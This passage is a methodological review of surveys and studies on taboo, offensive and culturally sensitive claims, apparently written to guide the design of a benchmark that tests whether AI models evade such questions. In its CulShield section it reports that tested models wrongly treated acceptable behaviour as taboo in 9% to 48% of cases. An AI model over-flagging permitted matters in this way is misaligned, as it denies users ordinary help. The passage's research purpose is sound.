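The team began in early 2021 by interviewing 41 scholars with doctorates in psychology or related fields (Dolan, 2024, *Psychology professors often self-censor on controversial topics, study finds*). From the interviews, they drew ten conclusions that seemed to be taboo in the profession. These appear here as survey items, slightly shortened, and listing a claim does not imply that it is true or false.

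- Sexual coercion probably evolved because it gave some evolutionary advantage to the men who practised it.
- Gender bias is not the main reason why women are under-represented in science and engineering.
- Academia discriminates against Black people.
- Biological sex is binary for the vast majority of people.
- The social sciences in the United States discriminate against conservatives.
- Racial bias is not the main reason for higher crime rates among Black than among White Americans.
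- Men and women have different psychological characteristics because of evolution.
- Genes account for at least 10% of the variance in racial differences on intelligence tests.
- Social influence sometimes produces a transgender identity.
- Racial and gender diversity in a workplace often makes performance worse.

Later that year, the team emailed 4,603 psychology professors at highly ranked American institutions, and 470 answered at least some of the questions. According to Young (2024), in *Self-censorship, controversy and taboo in psychological science*, professors rated how true or false they believed each claim to be, how reluctant they would be to share that belief if the subject came up in a professional setting such as a conference, and how far the field should discourage scholars from testing the claim. None of these questions is about offence, but the second comes closest to measuring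 social sensitivity because it concerns the negative consequences of speaking.

For each of the ten claims, some professors were 100% certain that it was true and others were 100% certain that it was false. The average belief was near the midpoint of the scale on six claims, partly because confident answers on opposite sides averaged out. Professors' reluctance to share their views varied just as widely, from none to extreme. Most didn't want to discourage research on any of the claims. Support for discouraging research was highest for the claim about genes and test scores, though professors disagreed about that too.

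As they stand, these items would make a poor test of evasion. A model can reasonably hedge where psychology professors contradict each other, at least until someone has reviewed the evidence separately. The professors' beliefs can't replace that review because, as Young points out, there is no way to tell how well each professor knew each subject. The wording is also ambiguous, since a claim that something "sometimes" happens is literally true if it happens once, but a professor may have rated the broader claim it seemed to stand for.

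Anyone who reuses the reluctance question should also change it, because it is about the professor's own belief, whatever it is. A professor who thinks a claim is false, and whose colleagues agree, can say so at a conference without risk and will report no reluctance. The average therefore depends on both how many professors hold the risky view and how risky it is. Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues found that professors who were more confident in the taboo conclusions also censored themselves more, which suggests that mainly one answer to each question is risky to give.

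The College Fix, a campus news site, quotes the finding that more conservative professors self-censored more on all ten conclusions. One of the ten is that academia discriminates against Black people, and professors who deny this may have more to lose by speaking than those who agree. The reluctance ratings alone therefore cannot show which answer people are afraid to give. The form in the previous section avoids this problem by naming an answer and asking how reluctant the rater would be to say it "if you believed it".

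Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues warn that if the experts who believe a claim are the ones who stay quiet about it, published statements and conference talks will make the claim look less accepted than it is. Researchers who rely on experts to judge evidence should therefore collect those judgements privately. Tenure does not solve the problem, since tenured professors reported as much self-censorship as untenured ones and as much fear of the consequences, including being fired.

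Male professors believed eight of the ten claims more strongly than female professors did. For example, men were fairly confident that evolution has given men and women different psychological characteristics, while women were undecided. Women believed more strongly that academia discriminates against Black people, and the two groups differed less on whether it discriminates against conservatives. Men also censored themselves more. Younger, more left-leaning and female professors were generally more opposed to controversial scholarship.

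Another survey found a similar pattern outside psychology. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (2023) cites a national survey of American faculty in which between 6% and 36% supported condemning or investigating colleagues who make controversial claims. Support was again higher among younger, more left-leaning and female faculty. However, the survey measured views on how scholars should be treated, and a person can find a claim upsetting without wanting anyone investigated for it.

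The response rate was just over 10%, so the exact figures are uncertain. The 470 respondents resembled the wider group demographically, but they may care more about taboos than the professors who didn't reply. The bias could run in either direction, because professors who resent the climate had a reason to reply and the most frightened had a reason not to, even with a promise of anonymity. For anyone who wants to copy the method, the interviews matter more than the response rate, because the 41 people interviewed determined what the other 470 could rate.

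*Taboo Topics in the Teaching of Psychology* (Boysen, Wylie and colleagues, 2025), a poster from McKendree University, reports a smaller survey that adapted the earlier questions for teaching and let respondents choose the topics. The 146 respondents, all full-time psychology faculty at four-year American colleges, named topics they considered taboo to teach. Those who did not believe that taboos exist named topics they considered sensitive instead.

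Gender or biological sex was the most common taboo topic, with 30 of the 187 mentions (16%). Bias had 12% and race differences 10%, and no other named topic had more than 7%. The professors attributed 37% of the taboos to conservative ideology, 28% to liberal ideology, and the rest to both equally or to neither. A reader of the ten research claims might have expected liberal ideology to account for more than conservative ideology. The difference in audience may partly explain this, since students, parents and state politicians may object to different topics than colleagues at a conference. Respondents named abortion, evolution and religion among the topics, and of these only evolution is on the earlier list.

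Boysen and colleagues conclude that psychology has no universal taboos, but their method could hardly have found one, because people who name topics from memory give only the first few that occur to them. A professor who listed only "race differences" may find abortion just as hard to teach. To test whether a taboo is universal, researchers would have to show everyone the same list. Open questions are a good way to draw up that list, but having people rate each item makes the items easier to compare. "Gender or biological sex" is also a subject rather than a claim, so a benchmark author would still need to work out which statements about it cause the difficulty.

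### What the public calls hateful or offensive

Pollsters have asked much larger and more varied groups about fixed lists of statements. In August 2017, the polling company YouGov asked 2,300 American adults about 12 kinds of remark for the *2017 Free Speech and Tolerance Survey* (2017) by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Respondents labelled each remark hateful, offensive but not hateful, or neither. The table gives results for six of them. The last two columns add the shares who chose "hateful" and "offensive, but not hateful", so they may be off by a point due to rounding.

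| A person who says that... | Hateful: Democrats | Hateful: Republicans | Hateful or offensive: Democrats | Hateful or offensive: Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one race is genetically superior to another | 66% | 47% | 96% | 89% |
| all white people are racist | 35% | 47% | 91% | 90% |
| the police are racist | 19% | 42% | 73% | 88% |
| transgender people have a mental disorder | 52% | 17% | 92% | 64% |
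| illegal immigrants should be deported | 38% | 9% | 82% | 37% |
| Islam is taking over Europe | 27% | 8% | 74% | 35% |

The partisan gap on a statement can look quite different depending on whether researchers count only "hateful" answers or "offensive" ones as well. On the statement that all white people are racist, the parties are 12 points apart when only "hateful" counts, but one point apart when "offensive" is included. On the statement about deportation, including "offensive" widens the gap from 29 points to 45.

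The survey treats "offensive" and "hateful" as steps on one scale, although "offensive" describes a reaction and "hateful" describes a motive. Someone might find a remark deeply offensive but think the speaker meant no harm. In the same survey, 69% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans agreed that people usually have bad intentions when they express offensive opinions. Some of the party gap on "hateful" may therefore come from different views about speakers' intentions, so questions meant to measure discomfort should not ask about motive.

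Party is also a rough measure of political outlook. The Cato Institute's summary compares liberals with conservatives, and most of its gaps are wider. 90% of liberals and 47% of conservatives rated saying that homosexuality is a sin as hateful or offensive, a gap of 43 points, compared with 34 points between Democrats and Republicans. The ideological gap is also wider than the party gap on women in combat roles (40 points versus 32) and Islam in Europe (46 versus 39), but about the same on deportation. A panel should probably record both party and ideology, since each party includes people who disagree with most of its members on a given issue.

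Republicans were more likely than Democrats, by over a percentage point, to object to just two of the 12 remarks in the Cato survey, those about the police and about America being an evil country. Most Democrats objected to these too. The statements about deportation and Islam offended most Democrats but not most Republicans, and no statement did the reverse. Democrats may take offence more readily, or Cato's staff may have thought of more statements that offend Democrats. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody knows what a fair sample of offensive statements would look like.

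Cato used these numbers to argue that offensive speech would be difficult to regulate because Americans cannot agree on what it is, and that trying to regulate it would shut down debate. It therefore had a reason to choose statements that divide people. That doesn't make the percentages wrong, since YouGov ran the fieldwork and Cato published the full tables. But how often partisans disagree about the listed statements is a poor guide to how often they disagree about claims in general.

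Most of the 12 remarks would be unsuitable for an evasion test. Three are slurs or vulgar names, and others are moral or policy positions, such as the view that women should not fight in combat. Some of the rest can be checked against evidence, but most of those would need more precise wording first. For example, "Islam is taking over Europe" would have to become a question about population shares or projections. People might react differently to that version, so Cato's percentages may not apply to it.

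The survey also asked whether the political climate prevented people from saying things they believe because others might find them offensive, and 73% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats agreed. Republicans were therefore more likely to feel silenced, even though Democrats took offence more often at the items on Cato's list. The gap was smaller in January 2024, when pollsters asked how often people had censored themselves over the past month and 28% of Republicans and 22% of Democrats answered "fairly" or "very" often. The surveys were seven years apart, so the wording may not explain the whole difference, but answers to a general complaint about the political climate probably follow party lines more closely than reports of recent behaviour do.

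### Asking people to pick the worst

That 2024 survey came from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), which campaigns for free speech. It asked about offence in a different way, giving respondents a list of statements and asking them to pick the most offensive. FIRE described the statements as controversial but protected by the First Amendment. The Polarization Research Lab, a collaboration between three American universities, ran the survey with 1,000 adults. FIRE's *First National Speech Index shows a mixed bag for free speech* (2024) reports the results.

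| Statement | Democrats who picked it | Republicans who picked it |
|---|---|---|
| January 6th was a peaceful protest | 21% | not reported |
| Abortion should be completely illegal | 16% | not reported |
| America got what it deserved on 9/11 | 15% | 22% |
| All whites are racist oppressors | not reported | 25% |
| Black Lives Matter is a hate group | not reported | 11% |

Each party's top choice is what most people would guess, but no more than a quarter of either party chose any one statement. The sample had only a few hundred Democrats, so the gap between their first and second choices could easily be chance. 11% of Republicans chose the statement about Black Lives Matter, a statement people usually associate with the political right. The forced choice shows that some Republicans strongly dislike it, though an author listing "things that offend conservatives" would probably have left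 it out.

The bigger problem with having people pick one item is that it discards almost all of their views on the others. In Cato's survey, where people judged each remark separately, 91% of Democrats and 90% of Republicans called a statement similar to FIRE's one about white oppressors hateful or offensive. FIRE's figures make its statement look offensive mainly to Republicans. The comparison is loose because the surveys were seven years apart and Cato's wording was milder. But in FIRE's format, a Democrat who found the statement about white oppressors very offensive, and the one about January 6th slightly more so, would count only toward the second. Researchers need a separate rating of every item to produce a sensitivity score.

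Democrats and Republicans differed over which statement they found most offensive, but similar shares of each party supported restrictions on a person who had made the statement they chose. FIRE found that 71% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans opposed letting such a person teach at the local college, and 45% of each supported removing the person's book from the public library.

A year later, FIRE changed the format and had people judge each statement on its own, so comparing the two editions cannot show whether either party's choice had changed. FIRE's *POLL* (2025), a press release on the January 2025 edition, reports that 40% of Americans found it very or extremely offensive to say that transgender people have a mental disorder, but it does not divide its figures by party. In Cato's survey eight years earlier, 79% had called the same statement hateful or offensive. "Very or extremely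 offensive" is a much higher bar than "offensive", which alone could explain the difference, so the lower figure may not mean that people had become less sensitive.

The 2025 edition is more useful for comparing populations, because FIRE put four of the same statements to college students that year. FIRE's *2026 College Free Speech Rankings* (2025) covers 68,510 undergraduates at 257 institutions, surveyed between January and June 2025. The students said whether their college should allow a speaker who had previously expressed each idea, not how offensive they found it.

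| Statement | Adults who found it offensive | Students who would not allow the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Children should be able to transition without parental consent | 59% | 51% |
| The police are just as racist as the Ku Klux Klan | 51% | 62% |
| Black Lives Matter is a hate group | 45% | 76% |
| Transgender people have a mental disorder | 40% | 74% |

In the press release, the adult percentages for the last two statements count answers of "very" or "extremely" offensive, and those for the first two seem to use the same threshold. The two columns measure different things, so only the order of the statements can be compared. Both liberal statements ranked above both conservative ones among adults and below them among students. Unless the different questions explain this reversal, a benchmark team that recruited its raters on a university campus would rank these four items in almost the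 reverse of the adults' order.

FIRE also asked the students which topics were difficult to discuss openly and honestly on their campus, and they could select more than one. The most common choice was the Israeli-Palestinian conflict (53%), followed by abortion (46%), the 2024 presidential election (42%) and transgender rights (41%). About a third chose racial inequality, immigration or gun control. Only 14% chose climate change, 14% crime and 12% China. These national figures combine students of all political views, so they don't show whether liberals and conservatives find the same topics difficult to discuss. FIRE reports large differences between campuses. At Barnard College in New York, where there had been prolonged protests over the war in Gaza, 90% of students selected the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

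The question is about what can be said on campus, so it is closer to a predicted-reaction rating than to a report of the student's own discomfort. It also covers whole topics rather than specific questions, and a student who finds abortion hard to discuss may have no trouble with a question about how many abortions took place last year. Topic lists help researchers decide where to look for sensitive items, but each item still needs its own rating.

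Such lists also go out of date. In 2025, 42% of students found the presidential election hard to discuss, up from 31% the year before. The next edition, from September 2026, includes 62,997 students at 261 colleges. JNS's *University of Chicago tops FIRE free-speech ranking, NYU comes in last* reports that the Israeli-Palestinian conflict was still first, at 50%, but that Donald Trump (46%) and Charlie Kirk (44%) had moved ahead of abortion. Kirk, a conservative activist, was not on the previous year's list. An assassin killed him at Utah Valley University in September 2025, and nearly two-thirds of students there said he was difficult to discuss.

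FIRE has an interest in these results too, since it campaigns against censorship and gave 166 of the 257 colleges a failing grade. "Hostile" is FIRE's own description of the climate for speech on campus. Giving students 20 topics to choose from also encourages them to find something difficult, though 13% chose none. For choosing benchmark topics, the ranking of topics is likely to be more trustworthy than the headline percentages.

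### The same finding with the sexes swapped

Polls compare statements that differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell what about them causes offence. For example, "The police are racist" and "Islam is taking over Europe" have different subjects, targets and degrees of exaggeration. An experiment can change one feature and keep the rest the same. Stewart-Williams, Wong and colleagues (2022) did this in *People react more positively to female- than to male-favoring sex differences* by inventing a scientific finding and reversing which sex it favoured.

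The 303 participants, almost all from the United States or the United Kingdom, each read a made-up popular-science article about a difference between men and women. Half read about drawing ability and half about how often people lie. In some versions women drew better or lied less, and in others men did. Participants then rated the research on seven-point scales, including how plausible, offensive, harmful, upsetting and sexist it was. The researchers combined the answers into a single score for how positively each person reacted.

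People reacted 0.58 standard deviations less positively when the finding favoured men than when it favoured women. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, someone who read the female-favouring version would react more positively than someone who read the male-favouring one about 66% of the time. Men and women both preferred the findings that favoured women, and the researchers detected no difference in how strongly. Men were somewhat more positive about the research in general.

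The further left participants placed themselves, the more negatively they reacted to findings that favoured men, but political outlook did not predict reactions to findings that favoured women. The link with politics disappeared once the researchers accounted for how privileged participants thought men were, so this belief explained much of what looked like a political difference. A panel study could test for this by asking a few questions about relevant beliefs as well as party.

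Participants also predicted how the average man and the average woman would respond. As with the predictions of harm, they misjudged other people's reactions, this time by overestimating how much each sex would prefer findings that favoured it. They expected men to prefer the male-favouring findings by 1.66 standard deviations, but men modestly preferred the female-favouring ones. They correctly expected women to prefer the female-favouring findings, but predicted an effect of 2.38 standard deviations, about 3.6 times the real one.

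The experiment repeated one that the same group had published a year earlier, and most of the results held up, but the effect on offence is less certain than the effect on the combined score. People in the original study found the male-favouring results more offensive. For the replication, Stewart-Williams and colleagues list harm, upset and sexism among the ratings that differed, but not offence. They also used only two fairly trivial traits, and acknowledge that a finding about intelligence might provoke a different reaction.

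The experiment also supports having raters judge each possible answer as well as the question. For example, answering "Do men and women differ in how often they lie?" would probably take more candour if the evidence showed that men lie less often than women.

### Three patterns of disagreement

These surveys suggest that people can respond to a claim in three ways: nearly everyone finds it offensive, mostly one side does, or people disagree within each group. A simple rule can sort Cato's 12 remarks into these categories, though the result depends on arbitrary cutoffs. Here, "nearly everyone" means that at least 80% of both parties call a remark hateful or offensive, and "one side" means that a majority of one party and a minority of the other do.

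Six of the remarks offend nearly everyone by this rule. Three are the insults, and the other three are the claims that one race is genetically superior, that all white people are racist, and that America is an evil country. Rejecting such statements requires no candour from a model, as with Holocaust denial. Pollsters have had no reason to look for claims that offend nearly everyone but are well supported.

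Only the remarks about deportation and about Islam in Europe offend one party but not the other, and both offend Democrats. FIRE's statement about children transitioning without parental consent might offend Republicans but not Democrats, but the press release does not include figures by party. Anyone who wants a test with equal numbers of items that offend each side will have to write new items and have people rate them.

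Majorities of both parties find the remaining four remarks offensive, but a sizeable minority of at least one party does not. Republicans split almost evenly over whether it is hateful or offensive to say that homosexuality is a sin (51% to 46%) or that women should not fight in combat (51% to 48%). The other two are the remarks about the police and about transgender people. An author who assumed that all Republicans react the same way to any of these statements would be wrong about a large part of the party.

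Disagreement within parties is considerable even on the most partisan remark, the one about deportation, which offended 82% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans. If the parties are treated as equal in size and independents are left out, the average is 59.5%. The total variance of a yes-or-no answer is the share who say yes times the share who say no, here 0.595 × 0.405, or about 0.241. The variance between parties is the square of half the gap, 0.225², or about 0.051. Party therefore accounts for about 21% of the variance, and the other 79% is among people who share a party. On the remark about homosexuality, party accounts for about 13%.

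Religion, age, gender and race explain some of the variation that party does not. Among evangelical Protestants, 44% considered it hateful or offensive to call homosexuality a sin, compared with 81% of people with no religion. That 37-point gap is slightly larger than the one between the parties. Age matters more for the remark about women in combat, which offended 79% of people aged 18 to 24 and 48% of those aged 65 or over. The same remark offended 73% of women and 60% of men. The remark about deportation offended 76% of Latino, 72% of Black and 54% of White respondents.

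Religious people are more often Republican and young people are less often religious, so the gaps between groups can't be added together. The smaller groups also have wider margins of error than the three points Cato gives for the whole sample. Still, the gaps show that age, religion and ethnicity matter for different remarks, sometimes in ways a test author would not expect. For example, saying that the police are racist offended 71% of Black respondents, compared with 80% of White respondents.

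## Does a sensitivity score hold in another country?

Most of the ratings described so far came from Americans. A team testing chatbots in Brazil or India could reuse them if people there ranked the questions in the same order and found them about as sensitive. Psychologists began gathering evidence on this in the 1950s, when they asked different populations to judge the statements in personality tests.

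### Ratings of personality statements

The psychologist Allen Edwards wanted to stop people from choosing answers that made them look good on his Personal Preference Schedule, a questionnaire about needs such as achievement, order and affiliation. American college students rated how socially desirable each statement was, and Edwards paired statements with similar ratings so that respondents couldn't simply pick the one that sounded better. But the pairs only work for people who share the students' idea of what sounds good.

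*The stability of social desirability judgments* (Diers, 1958) compared the American ratings with those of 226 students at the University of British Columbia, 70 male Hungarian university students, 40 young female offenders in Canada and five other groups. Ratings from every pair of groups were significantly correlated, and Diers concluded that many different groups share an attitude about what is desirable. But with 135 statements in the questionnaire, a correlation of only about 0.22 would be significant at the 1% level she used, so significance alone doesn't show that the groups agreed closely.

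Her results for the pairs were less encouraging. Statements that Edwards had matched were also well matched for the British Columbia students, but not for the Hungarians or the young offenders. Compared with the North American students, the Hungarians thought more highly of order and aggression and less highly of affiliation. The young offenders lived in the same country as the British Columbia students, so the matching can also fail between groups within a country.

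In a Japanese study, *Application of the Edwards Personal Preference Schedule to Japanese*, Iwahara and Sugimura (1965) collected desirability ratings of the same 135 statements and reported the sizes of the correlations.

| Groups compared | Correlation between their ratings |
|---|---|
| Japanese men and women | 0.96 |
| Japanese men and young male offenders | 0.85 |
| Japanese and Americans | 0.48 |

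A correlation of 0.48 means that one country's ratings account for about 23% of the variation in the other's. The paired statements matched much less closely in Japan, scoring 0.20 compared with 0.85 in the United States on a measure where 1 is a perfect match. Rewriting statements to equalise their desirability raised the Japanese figure to about 0.7, but this repair also required collecting new ratings.

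Agreement within Japan did not reveal this. Iwawaki, Okuno and Cowen found a similarly high correlation, 0.954, between the ratings that 40 male and 40 female Japanese students gave to 148 adjectives describing people. Likewise, almost perfect agreement between the men and women on a benchmark team's panel would not show whether the scores would hold in another country.

Personality statements also tend to raise the correlation between countries, because they range from plainly admirable to plainly shameful and people almost anywhere will put kindness above cruelty. Candidate questions for an evasion test are mostly meant to be uncomfortable, so they cover a narrower range, and the same amount of disagreement between countries would lower the correlation more.

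Political and religious claims also depend more on local history. *The conceptual link between social desirability and cultural normativity* (Bou Malham and Saucier, 2016) reviews the research and treats it as unresolved whether people everywhere consider the same characteristics desirable. Nations tend to rank broad values similarly, with benevolence near the top and power near the bottom. There is weaker evidence that they agree on specific behaviours. When Mexicans listed behaviours they considered socially desirable or undesirable, their list only partly overlapped with the behaviours in a standard questionnaire. The paper cites the principle that cultures differ less in their values than in what they count as an instance of a value. For example, people in two countries may both believe in respecting religion but disagree about whether it is disrespectful to ask how often priests commit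 crimes.

### Why a high correlation is not enough

Even a perfect correlation would not make scores interchangeable. Suppose panels in two countries rate the same five items for discomfort on a scale from 1 to 5, and a benchmark keeps every item that averages at least 3.

| Item | Country A | Country B | Kept in A? | Kept in B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | no | no |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | no | yes |
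| 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | no | yes |
| 4 | 3.0 | 4.0 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | yes | yes |

Country B rates each item exactly one point higher than country A, so the correlation is 1, but the cut-off keeps two items in A and four in B. A correlation only shows whether items rated high in one country tend to be rated high in the other. It doesn't change if every rating in one country rises by a point, or if the distances between those ratings double.

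The team could avoid the problem by keeping the top two items in each country, which would be items 4 and 5 in both. That is reasonable if the aim is to find each country's most sensitive questions. It would be misleading if people in country A don't much mind any of the five, because the team would still label two of them sensitive.

A sensitivity score may not hold in another country because raters there rank the questions differently or rate the whole set higher or lower. A team comparing countries should report the difference in average scores as well as the correlation.

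### Offensive comments in 21 countries

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), the largest international comparison of this kind, reports how offensive comments seemed to 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. Each person judged 40 items, mostly social media comments, on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments.

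Judging by earlier ratings, half of the comments were likely to provoke disagreement. Another 40% mentioned groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion, and the remaining 10% expressed moral sentiments. People therefore disagree more about this collection than they would about ordinary text, but the comments resemble the material that a benchmark of sensitive questions would use.

Average ratings differed between regions. According to *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on the same project, they were highest in the Arab countries (1.19 on a scale from 0 to 4) and Latin America (1.13). They were lowest, at 0.80, in both Oceania and what the team calls the Sinosphere, a group of East and South-East Asian countries. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, and the regional effect remained after separate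 adjustments for age, gender and socio-economic status.

Individual countries differed more, with Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina all averaging above 1.2 and China below 0.6. A difference of that size could easily move items across a cut-off, as in the two-country example. But Davani and colleagues are unsure how to interpret the Chinese figure. It may reflect Chinese norms about language or peculiarities of the Chinese raters, more than two-thirds of whom were aged 30 to 50, compared with less than half in every other country. The regional differences remained when the team excluded China.

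Country matters more to a sensitivity score than to any one person's rating. In these data, country accounted for 2.9% of the variance in ratings and region for another 0.7%, while differences between individuals accounted for 39.5%, so knowing that someone is Brazilian would help little in predicting her reaction to a comment. But a sensitivity score is an average, and averaging over 100 raters shrinks the 39.5 for individual differences to about 0.4. The 2.9 for country stays the same because everyone on a national panel shares it.

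The 2.9% also measures only how much higher or lower a country's raters score comments overall, not how much countries disagree about which comments are worse. Some comments split the regions evenly. One complained about transgender athletes and blamed feminism. Most raters considered it offensive in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania, but not in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, the Indian region or the Sinosphere. Another asked whether growing American support for abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Again, most raters considered it offensive in North America and the Arab countries, but not in Western Europe or sub-Saharan Africa.

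Conservative regions did not reliably side with each other in these examples, but the examples are weak evidence about any particular region. With as few as three raters per region, one person can change the majority, and the team picked these comments out of thousands because they divided the regions most. The pattern across categories is more reliable. Comments that mentioned social groups produced more disagreement between regions than the randomly selected ones, even though the team had chosen the random ones to be divisive.

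People agreed only slightly more with others in their own region than with people elsewhere. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, North Americans scored 0.14 among themselves and 0.11 with outsiders. In the Sinosphere, both figures were 0.09. A national panel therefore needs enough people to average out the many disagreements within the country before anyone compares its scores with another country's.

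Some of that disagreement relates to moral values, which Davani and colleagues measured with a 36-statement questionnaire. They found that concerns about *care* (avoiding harm to others) and *purity* (avoiding bodily or spiritual contamination) helped to explain the regional differences. Someone who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, compared with 0.05 points for purity. A country's average on either concern did not significantly predict its ratings. Recording moral values might help a team understand its panel, but these effects are too small for it to replace recruiting people in each country.

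### Do cultural values matter beyond age, gender and ethnicity?

National panels may also differ in who joins them. If the Indian raters are young men and the British raters are older women, an apparent difference between countries could be due to age or sex. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, tried to separate these influences. They searched for datasets of safety ratings that recorded both the demographics and the geographical background of raters, and found only eight, including D3CODE and DIVE, the collection of images that people rated for harm to themselves and others.

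Saakyan and colleagues placed raters on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which political scientists derived from the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on survival to one on self-expression. Countries with similar values and histories form cultural zones. The researchers then fitted a series of statistical models to each dataset. The simplest accounted for differences in how harsh the raters were and how bad the items were. They next added age, gender and, where available, ethnicity, then added cultural zone and tested whether it improved the fit.

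Adding raters' cultural zone helped explain differences between their ratings in six of the eight datasets. Across all eight, it reduced the unexplained variation between raters by a modest 4.64% on average. That average falls to about 2.7% without CulturalFrames, where the reduction was 18.5%. Raters from each culture in that dataset judged a different set of images, so differences between the images may have contributed. In D3CODE, where raters everywhere judged the same pool of comments, the reduction was 4.8%. In DIVE, cultural zone added nothing detectable once demographics were included, perhaps because all the raters lived in Britain or the United States.

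These models estimate whether a zone rates everything higher or lower. To find disagreements about particular items, the team divided the map into four quadrants and looked for items that only one quadrant would consider unsafe. For each quadrant, they used the votes to estimate the probability that a majority of people there would call the item unsafe. They multiplied this by the probability, for each of the other quadrants, that a majority would not, and flagged the item if the result exceeded 0.5.

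For example, one comment in D3CODE called the Roman Catholic Church disgusting. All five raters from the traditional, self-expressive quadrant considered it harmful, and none of the eight from the secular, self-expressive quadrant did. If we assume, before seeing the ratings, that every rate of objection is equally likely, the probability that a majority objects is about 98% in the traditional quadrant and 0.2% in the secular one. The probability that a majority objects in the traditional quadrant but not in the secular one is therefore 0.98 × 0.998, or about 0.98, far above the threshold.

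About 10% of items in most of the datasets met this standard, and about 3% did when the threshold was raised to 0.7. Saakyan and colleagues call this a rough estimate, and it may be too high because a quadrant needed only three votes to count. If two of three raters in one quadrant object to an item and none of three in another do, the result is about 0.64, which is enough to flag the item if no other quadrant has votes. Splits like that will often happen by chance, even between groups that don't differ.

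Some items may also be flagged because a group of raters scores most items higher, not because of a specific cultural objection. In the two-country example, only country B's raters would put items 2 and 3 above the cut-off, although both countries rank all five items in the same order. The same may have happened in D3CODE, where 289 of the 485 flagged comments were unsafe only to the traditional, survival-oriented quadrant. If people in that quadrant rate most comments slightly higher, theirs will often be the only ratings above the cut-off. The analysis also counted any rating above "not offensive at all" as unsafe, so small differences in how raters use the bottom of the scale could considerably affect which comments were flagged.

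### The same score for different reasons

Raters in two countries can give an item the same score for different reasons. Andreenkova (2017), in *Sensitive questions in cross-national comparative surveys*, reports a survey about which questions people in nine former Soviet countries consider sensitive. Respondents viewed some subjects, such as income and risky behaviour, in much the same way across all nine countries, but differed considerably on others. These countries spent decades under one government, so countries with less shared history may well differ more.

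Andreenkova classified the questions by why people found them sensitive. Some touch on legal or political norms, some on social or moral norms, and others on what is polite to discuss or what counts as private. In her account, the reason also affects whether people avoid the question, give a false answer or refuse to take part in the survey.

When a panel rates questions for a chatbot, a question about the head of state's wealth might average 3.5 in one country because criticising him is a crime, and 3.5 in another because his supporters find it insulting. Separate ratings of discomfort, offence and reluctance to speak would at least show that the two scores have different causes. Asking raters what they fear would show more.

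Fear can also distort the ratings. Andreenkova warns that people may answer highly sensitive questions inaccurately, which can make the link between sensitivity and behaviour look weaker than it is. People under censorship might deny that a question about Tiananmen Square makes them uncomfortable, since admitting discomfort would suggest that they know what happened. A low average from such a panel would be weak evidence that the subject is harmless there, so a team might need to interview people abroad or use anonymous methods.

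### Building items from local taboos

A team can also start from what each country considers taboo instead of using the same list of items everywhere. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*. Their benchmark, CulShield, is based on 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories. They collected text about each country from websites and had GPT-4o extract possible taboos. They kept a taboo if it came from an authoritative source, such as a government publication, or if at least two statements supported it. Three experts then checked each remaining taboo.

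Many of the questions come in pairs that differ only in the country. One asks whether a green hat is a suitable gift for a Chinese man, and the answer is no because in China the hat implies that his wife is unfaithful. The matching question asks about a Saudi Arabian, and the answer is yes because the hat has good associations for him. Without questions like the second, a model could score well by advising against everything. The tested models wrongly treated acceptable behaviour as taboo in 9% to 48% of cases, depending on the model and the language.

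The experts agreed almost perfectly, with a score of 0.91 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Raters of controversy and offence agreed far less in the studies above, but the experts had an easier job because they only checked that a taboo exists, while a rater panel reports how strongly people feel about it. Travel guides and government leaflets can document a custom long after most people have stopped caring about it. He and colleagues also label taboos that belong to one religion, region or ethnic group, such as the Tu people's rule against eating horses, mules and donkeys, which a national average would hide.

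CulShield is more about manners than evidence, so its questions wouldn't test whether a model states an unwelcome finding, but the way it was built could still be useful. Local researchers could propose factual questions that are awkward in their own country, and a local panel could rate them. Each question could be paired with one that asks the same thing about a country where the topic isn't sensitive. The pairs would have to be chosen carefully, because the evidence may also differ between the two countries.

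### Translation, rating habits and anchor items

If one country's ratings are a point higher than another's, people there may find the items more sensitive, the translation may be harsher than the original, or raters there may tend to choose higher numbers. A test should reflect real differences in sensitivity but correct for differences in translation and rating habits.

The usual way to check a translation is to translate it back and compare the result with the original. He and colleagues did this when they translated their English questions into Chinese and Spanish with Google Translate, because words such as "customs", which can mean traditions or border controls, are easy to mistranslate. Back-translation catches errors of meaning better than changes of tone. A neutral English word for an ethnic group could become a slightly rude one in another language and still come back as the neutral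 word. To detect this, researchers could recruit people fluent in both languages and randomly assign each person to one version. A difference between the two groups' ratings would then point to the wording, since the raters come from the same population.

The language of a question can also affect how a model answers it. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, gave culturally offensive answers to 71% of CulShield's disguised taboo questions in English, 77% in Chinese and 66% in Spanish. A question's sensitivity score and a model's answer should therefore come from the same language version.

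Davani and colleagues avoided translation by using only English comments and recruiting people who said they read and wrote English well. Everyone rated the same text, but fluent English speakers in Egypt or Vietnam may differ from their neighbours in education and outlook. The comments also came from English-language discussions, often about American politics, so subjects that are sensitive mainly elsewhere were unlikely to appear.

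Raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose "I do not understand this message" for about 6% of comments, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere. People in mostly English-speaking regions are unlikely to have understood English comments least, so raters elsewhere may have been more reluctant to admit confusion. Some of those raters' offensiveness ratings may have been guesses.

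Half of the raters were told that "extremely offensive" language means insulting, vulgar or hurtful words aimed at a person or group. Regional differences were somewhat smaller among these raters but still significant, so different interpretations of the label do not fully explain them.

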